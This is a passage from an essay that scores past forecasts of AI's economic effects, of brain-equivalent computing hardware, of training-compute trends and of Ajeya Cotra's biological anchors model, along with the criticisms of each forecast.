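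They also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points, and if it matched the effect of computers in the United States after 1995, by 0.8 points. This method avoids guessing four inputs, but it assumes that AI is comparable to two of the most successful technologies of the past century.

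Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs gave a higher estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They calculated that AI could automate a quarter of American work tasks and add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour or per worker. Labour productivity usually rises by more than total factor productivity because businesses also invest more. Haskel and Corrado list Acemoglu's estimate for labour productivity as 0.12 points, about a twelfth of the Goldman Sachs figure.

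The share of tasks explains little of this difference, since Goldman Sachs's figure of a quarter is close to Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent. Goldman Sachs assumed much wider adoption and larger savings per task, and added the output of displaced workers who find new jobs. Its ten-year period also begins only once adoption is widespread. A forecast without a fixed starting date is hard to score, because its defenders can say the period has not begun.

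Most other estimates fall between these two. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), which also models how industries buy from one another, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for total factor productivity. Haskel projected from investment in software and data instead of from tasks in a 2026 talk, according to an abstract from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. He estimated up to 1 point a year for American labour productivity and about 0.3 for Europe.

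### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists' median forecast for total factor productivity growth was 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. That is 0.2 percentage points above the recent rate and 0.4 percentage points above the US Congressional Budget Office's forecast. If AI explains the difference, the economists expect a larger effect than Acemoglu does and a smaller one than Aghion and Bunel do.

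The respondents also made forecasts for three levels of AI capability in 2030. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
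| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Even with such capable AI, the typical economist expects growth far below the 30 per cent a year in the explosive-growth models. The most common reason economists gave was that businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

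The survey is not an independent check on the models, because many of the economists study AI or growth and probably know the published estimates. Some of the capability forecasts already look cautious. The economists gave a 39 per cent chance to the "slow" scenario, in which AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. By late 2026, the best systems often finished software tasks of that length or longer.

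### Employment and productivity so far

The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed American occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to others after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that employment in exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages had not fallen. The mix of American occupations had changed little. The share of US adults in the labour force fell from 62.6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026, but an ageing population also lowers this share.

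The share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 per cent in late 2023 to 9 per cent in mid-2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. The survey counts a firm even if it uses AI for only one task, so it does not measure the share of tasks in Acemoglu's formula.

Productivity data are not yet enough to tell the estimates apart. Total factor productivity grew by about 1 per cent a year in the five years to 2025, which is compatible with all of them. If annual growth varies by about one percentage point around its trend, it would take about eleven years of data to distinguish a boost of 0.07 percentage points from one of 0.68 with reasonable confidence, even if everyone agreed on how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

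Researchers can check the inputs much sooner. The exposure figure of 19.9 per cent reflects what people thought systems like GPT-4, released in 2023, could do, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research and invention, as Aghion and Bunel say of their own version.

Acemoglu's answer could still prove accurate even if his inputs are wrong. If 60 per cent of GDP is exposed to AI but AI is profitable in only 8 per cent of that, the estimated productivity gain is again about 0.7 per cent, with the other inputs unchanged. Offsetting errors made the 1963 forecast of American energy use look excellent in 1980, and an accurate productivity forecast for 2034 could likewise hide a large misjudgment of AI capability. A forecast for the following decade that used the same inputs could then be badly wrong if businesses began using systems that had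 been capable all along.

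## Early forecasts of machine intelligence from computing power

Economic models of AI assume a given level of capability. For decades, the main quantitative way to forecast when AI systems would reach it was to compare computers with brains. Forecasters estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power to find when computers would match it.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimates how long supercomputers will take to match the brain's processing speed. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, and Bostrom expected a thousandfold increase in ten years, or 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the gap in orders of magnitude by this rate gives the wait. It is six years if the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a gap of 1.8 orders, and fourteen years if the brain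 performs 2 × 10¹⁶.

Such a forecast depends on the claims that hardware of a certain power will exist by a certain date and that machines will gain human abilities once it does. The trend in computing supports only the first claim.

### Turing's storage estimate

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) based his forecast on computer memory rather than speed. He described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

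Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He thought the machines of 1950 were already fast enough, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw programming as the main obstacle. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would take fifty years to write 10⁹ digits, if they threw nothing away. As a quicker method, he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

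### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most careful of the early brain estimates. He started from the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job and he knew how much computing they used. The calculation in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes as follows:

- The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, or 10⁸ in all.
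- It does this about ten times a second, which makes 10⁹ instructions a second.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which makes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explains that he switched to volume because brain neurons are much larger than retinal ones. With the 1998 paper's figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, scaling by neurons would have given only 10¹², a hundred times less than scaling by volume.

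Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had roughly a thirtieth of that estimated power and played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction.

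In 1998 a typical AI program had about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second to work with, so 10¹⁴ was 17.6 doublings away. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Those rates give 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec expected cheap machines to have the hardware in the 2020s, but he thought machines would not match the full range of human skills for half a century. *Rise of the Robots* also gives 2050.

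### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a larger estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed in about 2010 and a $1,000 computer in about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ but kept the date for the $1,000 computer. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

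In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009), who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the average, and put a 90 per cent chance on it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

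*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk in which Legg assumed that, in the early 2020s, desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

### The hardware forecasts

The table compares the forecasts with real machines. The 2025 prices are based on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that launched at about $2,000 and performs about 10¹⁴ ordinary 32-bit operations a second. The forecast for 2025 comes from SmartData Collective's report of another talk by Legg.

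| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: 10⁹ bits of storage by about 2000 | Supercomputers had about 8 × 10⁹ bits by 1990 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million before 2010 | A $6 million machine did this in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: the same for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | A PC with two graphics cards came close in 2009 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 in the 2020s | About 5 × 10¹³ in 2025 |
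| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer by about 2010 | Reached by 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | About 5 × 10¹³ in 2025 |
| Legg, 2009: 10¹⁸ in the fastest supercomputer by 2020 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| Legg, 2010: 10²⁰ in the fastest supercomputer by 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 |

Most of these are good forecasts compared with those of energy or economic growth. Moravec's is the most impressive, because he looked almost thirty years ahead. In 1990, $1,000 bought a million instructions a second, so the 2025 figure implies that computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months in between.

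The trend also continued past the point where specialists expected it to end. Moravec recalls that experienced engineers wrote many articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips were near their limits, and that similar articles appeared in 1996. People told Legg in 1990 and again in 2000 that supercomputer power could not keep growing exponentially for another decade, and they were wrong both times.

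The two worst forecasts depended on growth staying very fast. Kurzweil believed that the growth rate was rising, and his figure for a $1,000 computer was about 200 times too high even five years after his date. Prices instead began to fall more slowly. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) cites estimates that the cost of computing fell at a rate of tenfold every 12 years or so in the 2010s, compared with tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century.

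These scores depend on what counts as an operation. Graphics cards do many simple calculations in parallel but run ordinary programs far more slowly. None of the forecasters specified the precision of the calculations. At the lowest precision that AI systems use, the 2025 card performs up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which cuts Kurzweil's error from a factor of 200 to a factor of six.

### Whether ability followed

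The storage Turing specified was available by 1990, but no program in 2000 could do what he predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which interrogators conversed with both a person and a machine. Interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Turing had predicted 30 per cent. He expected this to take fifty years and it took at most 75, so the wait was longer than he expected by a factor of no more than 1.5. Kurzweil's version of the test is harder, because the rules of a bet he made in 2002 require interviews lasting hours.

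Moravec attributed AI's slow start to researchers' use of ever cheaper machines. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. Once researchers got faster computers, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. On this account, AI's abilities depend on the computing power that researchers can afford to use.

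AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017, shows the limits of this argument. It learned to play only one board game, Go, but its training took almost three times as much computing as a human childhood does by Moravec's estimate. At his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain would perform about 660 petaflop/s-days of computing in eighteen years. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

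Later systems learned far more, but training them took far more computing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 350 times the childhood figure. Moravec had partly foreseen this when he suggested that supercomputers with perhaps a thousand times a robot's power would do the learning at the factory, and that manufacturers would copy the results into cheaper machines. But he based his date on the computing power needed to run a mind, and did not estimate how much computing it would take to train one.

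Armstrong and Sotala had a more basic objection to arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguished grind, steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which people cannot schedule. Forecasters who relied on computing power assumed that AI needed only grind, but few had shown that no insight was missing. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

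How much computing AI requires also depends on what researchers know, and nobody had a way to estimate how that requirement would change. The biological anchors model of 2020 includes an attempt to estimate this change.

Legg's forecast of what machines would be able to do has been the best of the four so far. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came out in 2022, about two and a half years after that deadline. It could not process sound.

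Shane Legg's main forecast, which TIME reports he first made more than two decades ago, is unresolved. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he still gives a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

Legg's ranges were less stable than his central date. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in 2009 that someone 90 per cent sure of an eighteen-year window needed to explain why equally informed people disagreed. Legg's earlier range left at most a 10 per cent chance for dates after 2036, but in a 2011 interview he gave 10 per cent to dates after 2050. He later helped build the technology he was forecasting, as Frisch and Peierls had done.

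### What AI researchers expected

Early AI researchers were more optimistic than people who based their forecasts on computing power. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser John McCarthy held that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec's first estimate was 10¹² operations a second, which colleagues considered horribly pessimistic because their own machines performed only 10⁶.

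Opinion had already changed by 1973, when Donald Michie polled people working in or near AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers of 63 of them. One expected adult-level AI in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years and 26 in more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or about 2023. By 1998, according to Moravec, many long-time researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and suggested they would take a few centuries.

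Later surveys gave dates around the middle of this century. Open Philanthropy reports that when Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most cited living AI scientists, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2050. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives a median of 2035 for experts interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Researchers erred in both directions. Simon's date, 1985, passed without anything close to what he described. The sceptics of the 1990s now look much less accurate than Moravec or Legg, since AI systems prove famous theorems and often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. The dates given in surveys are still in the future. Forecasts based on counting operations changed less over time than those that followed the mood of the field. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between 1988 and 2004, but his date for cheap hardware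 barely moved because he also found that prices were falling faster.

### Experts, non-experts and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala tried to test the experts systematically. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a similar share of those they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expertise did not improve predictions on this question.

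They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The finding about experts came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" or on some other kind of argument. Kurzweil and Moravec therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

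| Group | Expecting AI in 10–25 years | Expecting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Forecasts differ between the groups, although the data are sparse. A cleaned version of AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, with 65 predictions, gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers among predictions made since 2000. Some of that gap is probably due to selection. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

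These findings do not measure accuracy, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived by 2012 and two groups that agree can both be right. For a prediction made in 2010, the cluster at 15 to 25 years means 2025 to 2035, which no longer looks foolish, although people often cite the cluster as proof that AI is always twenty years away.

### "AI and Compute" and the end of a trend

By 2018 forecasters could track the computing used to train AI systems, which is more closely tied to AI than the price of a computer. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the image-recognition system at the start of that period. For each system, OpenAI either counted the operations in the published design or multiplied the number of chips by their speed,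 the training time and an assumed utilization rate, usually a third. The two methods gave similar estimates for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

Before 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed the faster growth after 2012 mainly to researchers paying to use more chips at once. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit this growth, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

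Carey estimated how long the growth in training compute could remain affordable. Training compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. A technology company that could spend $20 billion would reach its limit in about four years, and a US government willing to spend 1 per cent of GDP, or $200 billion, would reach its limit in five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend that to ten. *On AI and Compute* estimated that the largest companies would reach their limit in roughly two and a half years. *AI and Compute*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, found that the trend would become unaffordable before 2030 even if computing per dollar doubled every two years.

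The trend ended almost immediately. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computing used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have required about 100 times the computing of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by 2021. In the roughly five years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, the old rate would have multiplied training computing by about 200,000, but GPT-4 used only about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

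The trend ended, as the critics had predicted, but long before the money could have run out. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million to train, less than a thousandth of Carey's $20 billion. Carey had called his dates upper limits on how long the growth could last. Between 2012 and 2017 researchers had gone from using a few chips to using thousands, and nobody could repeat that increase at the same pace without spending enough to need a business case.

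The slower growth then continued. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). At that rate, the cost would take almost nine years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion, about twice as long as Carey calculated for the original trend.

OpenAI published its 2018 computing trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those that existed then. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* drew a pessimistic lesson from the same figures. It argued that if computing had grown faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Both points were reasonable, and growth did slow, but systems far beyond those of 2018 still arrived within five years, using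 a small fraction of the computing that the trend implied.

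## The biological anchors model of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who had compared computers with brains had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but Cotra based her model on the much larger amount needed to train one. The model, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a median date of about 2052 and became the standard public model of when advanced AI would arrive.

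That date now looks late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts most current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022.

### How the model works

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, with about 10²³ FLOP. There was no theory of how much computation transformative AI would require, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

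| Anchor | Computing required | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
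| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

The neural-network anchors have most of the weight, and each is a product of three factors:

training compute = F × H × D

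F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience. H is the horizon, the seconds of experience it needs before it gets useful feedback, and D is the number of rounds of feedback. Cotra put the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's estimate, and assumed that a machine would probably need ten times more, so F is 10¹⁶. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the model's main critics, described her hypothetical network as having 300 trillion parameters and going through 10 trillion rounds of training. If D is 10¹³, a horizon of one second gives 10²⁹ FLOP and a horizon of one week gives about 6 × 10³⁴, more than eleven orders of magnitude above the compute used to train GPT-3. These are central values, and Cotra gave each anchor a wide range.

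She then forecast how much computing a developer could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly at first, then more slowly once it took up a noticeable share of GDP. Together these trends give effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the weighted share of the anchors' ranges that effective compute has passed by then. Cotra's best guesses gave about a 10 per cent chance by 2032, 50 per cent by 2052 and 75 per cent by 2085.

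In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI systems speed up AI research themselves. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Scoring the inputs

It is too early to judge the forecast date, but enough time has passed to check the inputs. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's estimates, which drew on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans for the next few years. Alexander reports the results and applies most of them to Cotra's model too. The table shows yearly growth, and the figure of 2.8 is derived from the other two in its column.

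| | Cotra and Davidson | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to cover 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually and takes about 22 years to gain twelve. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude annually and takes about 12 years. After five years, the faster rate yields about 230 times as much effective compute as the slower one.

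Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing, and so roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs also getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. Correcting that input alone cuts the predicted wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in computing cuts it to 18.

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. The example assumes a constant growth rate, whereas in her model spending growth eventually slows. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computing and better algorithms would raise effective compute by only about 1.7-fold a year, and the same gap would take about 50 years to close.

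Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox reran it with the later figures. This suggests that the model's structure was better than its inputs. Climate researchers used the same kind of test to separate bad physics from bad guesses about emissions, but they could compare their projections with measured temperatures. So far, the 2030 date can only be compared with other people's forecasts, and many of those people also think in terms of effective compute.

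### One study of image classifiers

Cotra warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six programs for classifying photographs, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had. The computing required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

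Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold for several reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on image classification, which has a clear measure of success, but nobody could work this way on transformative AI because nobody had built it. She also thought a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

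According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can vary by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains for that task, while the most advanced systems still had far more room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown's measurement, though sound, was therefore a poor guide to the rate of progress on those systems.

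On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the error, the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, came from using the study and about a third from lowering its result. If Cotra had kept the 1.7-fold rate, the wait in the simple example would have been 18 years, still far too long by the later figures.

She had spent her time on the requirement, which affects the date less than the growth rate does. At her rate of growth, a requirement ten times higher or lower moves the date by less than two years. An error in the requirement would have to exceed five orders of magnitude to move the date by ten years, but an ordinary-looking error in the growth rate moved it that far.

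### Nematodes and time horizons

Critics nevertheless concentrated on the anchors, and the evolution anchor was the easiest to criticize. It lies about twenty orders of magnitude above GPT-3, and nearly all of it comes from nematode worms, which are so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, though he admits this may have been luck.

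He also argues that experience has ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human-level AI. This doesn't quite follow, because the horizon in Cotra's model measures how much experience a network needs before it gets useful feedback, not how long a task it can finish. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts during its first stage of training. If such a model can learn to do day-long tasks, that is evidence for a short training horizon.

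### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on the method

Yudkowsky rejected the approach in a fictional dialogue published in 2021. He argued that machines and brains use computing so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from the other. He added that the first human-level AI might come from a design that Cotra's parameters did not describe. He also cited a half-joking law, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. A 2020 model with a median around 2050 fitted that law, which suggested to him that Cotra's adjustable inputs had produced a date that felt reasonable.

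Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, answered that the model was better at bounding the date than at predicting it exactly. It estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable. If researchers find a cheaper route first, the AI arrives sooner, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date even if nobody takes the expensive route. Karnofsky also denied that people who used the model had to accept a thirty-year forecast. His own median was forty years, and he knew people who had used the same analysis and expected fifteen or less.

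Treating the result as an upper limit answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but it makes the model less useful to anyone who needs a date, because a limit in the 2050s is compatible with an arrival in 2030 or 2045. Cotra also did not present her result only as a limit. She thought that some considerations made it too late and others made it too early, and settled on reading it as "a rough central estimate". The forecast went wrong because the route she had modelled became cheaper faster than she expected, not because researchers abandoned that expensive route for a different one, as Karnofsky had allowed they might.

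Yudkowsky's own technical prediction has not done well. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design, trained with the methods of the time, would level off soon after GPT-3, at about what he imagined GPT-4 would be. Systems descended from that design have gone much further, though this is not a clean test because developers also changed the training methods. He was right to expect AI sooner than the model forecast, and his argument for this did not depend on a new design. He thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before 2050, and so far the first seems to be happening.

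### A hidden dependence and narrow ranges

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a more practical criticism, arguing that the long report was mostly an elaboration of one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement will eventually become affordable, however absurd. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out *when* the computing becomes affordable is still useful. He added that AI seemed likely to reach human level before Moore's law ends, in which case the assumption would hardly matter.

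Nostalgebraist had picked the wrong input, but he was right that the result depended on one or two numbers with little support. He also briefly mentioned that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident. The model gave ranges for the anchors but single values for how fast computing got cheaper and algorithms improved, so its spread of dates left out much of the uncertainty about the growth rate. Cotra let readers change the inputs in an interactive version, but this helped only if they already suspected an input was wrong. Her published distribution gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. If she had treated every rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year as possible,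 the wait in the simple example would have ranged from 13 to 22 years, even without any uncertainty about the anchors.

Hobbhahn's own version had a median of 2036, which looks much more plausible, even though it assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, again far below the later estimate. His date was earlier partly because he cut the estimate of the computing needed to run the system by a factor of about 30 and put more weight on the anchors that required less computing. By the end of 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier.

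### Does the model deserve credit?

Alexander thinks the model came close to succeeding. Cotra assumed that progress would come mainly from more computing, that better algorithms would have much the same effect as extra computing, and that both trends would be smooth. All three assumptions, he finds, have held up well. Correcting two inputs, or even one, would have produced a forecast in 2020 that looks prescient today.

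A critic replied that a forecast should be judged by its answer, and that Cotra's answer was bad. Breaking a question into parts works only when people know enough to estimate the parts. In the critic's view, the nematodes showed that the process for choosing anchors was no longer grounded in reality, and averaging the anchors hid the problem. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts normal growth after averaging in two opposite extremes, the return of Christ and gifts of alien technology. The extremes may cancel out, but a government would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

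They also disagree about reasoning models, introduced in 2024, which compute for longer before they answer. The critic sees them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander sees a kink in the trend but considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They found that the leading models' yearly gain had nearly doubled from about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. If that is right, the faster rate would nearly halve the remaining wait. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none.

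The critic is right that correcting a forecast afterwards does not make it accurate. Alexander's defence would be stronger if the missing number had been easy to find in 2020, but Cotra knew of only two systematic studies. Even so, the model did about as well as specialists' direct judgment, since Müller and Bostrom's survey of leading AI scientists had also given a median of 2050. Crox could also find and replace the model's faulty input, which nobody can do with a survey answer.

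### How fast do algorithms improve?

The corrected inputs are also uncertain. The threefold figure matches a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, but most later estimates are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scale to separate the effect of computing from the effect of algorithms. They assumed that

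C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Without that rise, developers would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, more computing each year for the same gain. But the answer depends heavily on k. One family of Meta's models gave fourfold a year and another gave twentyfold, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

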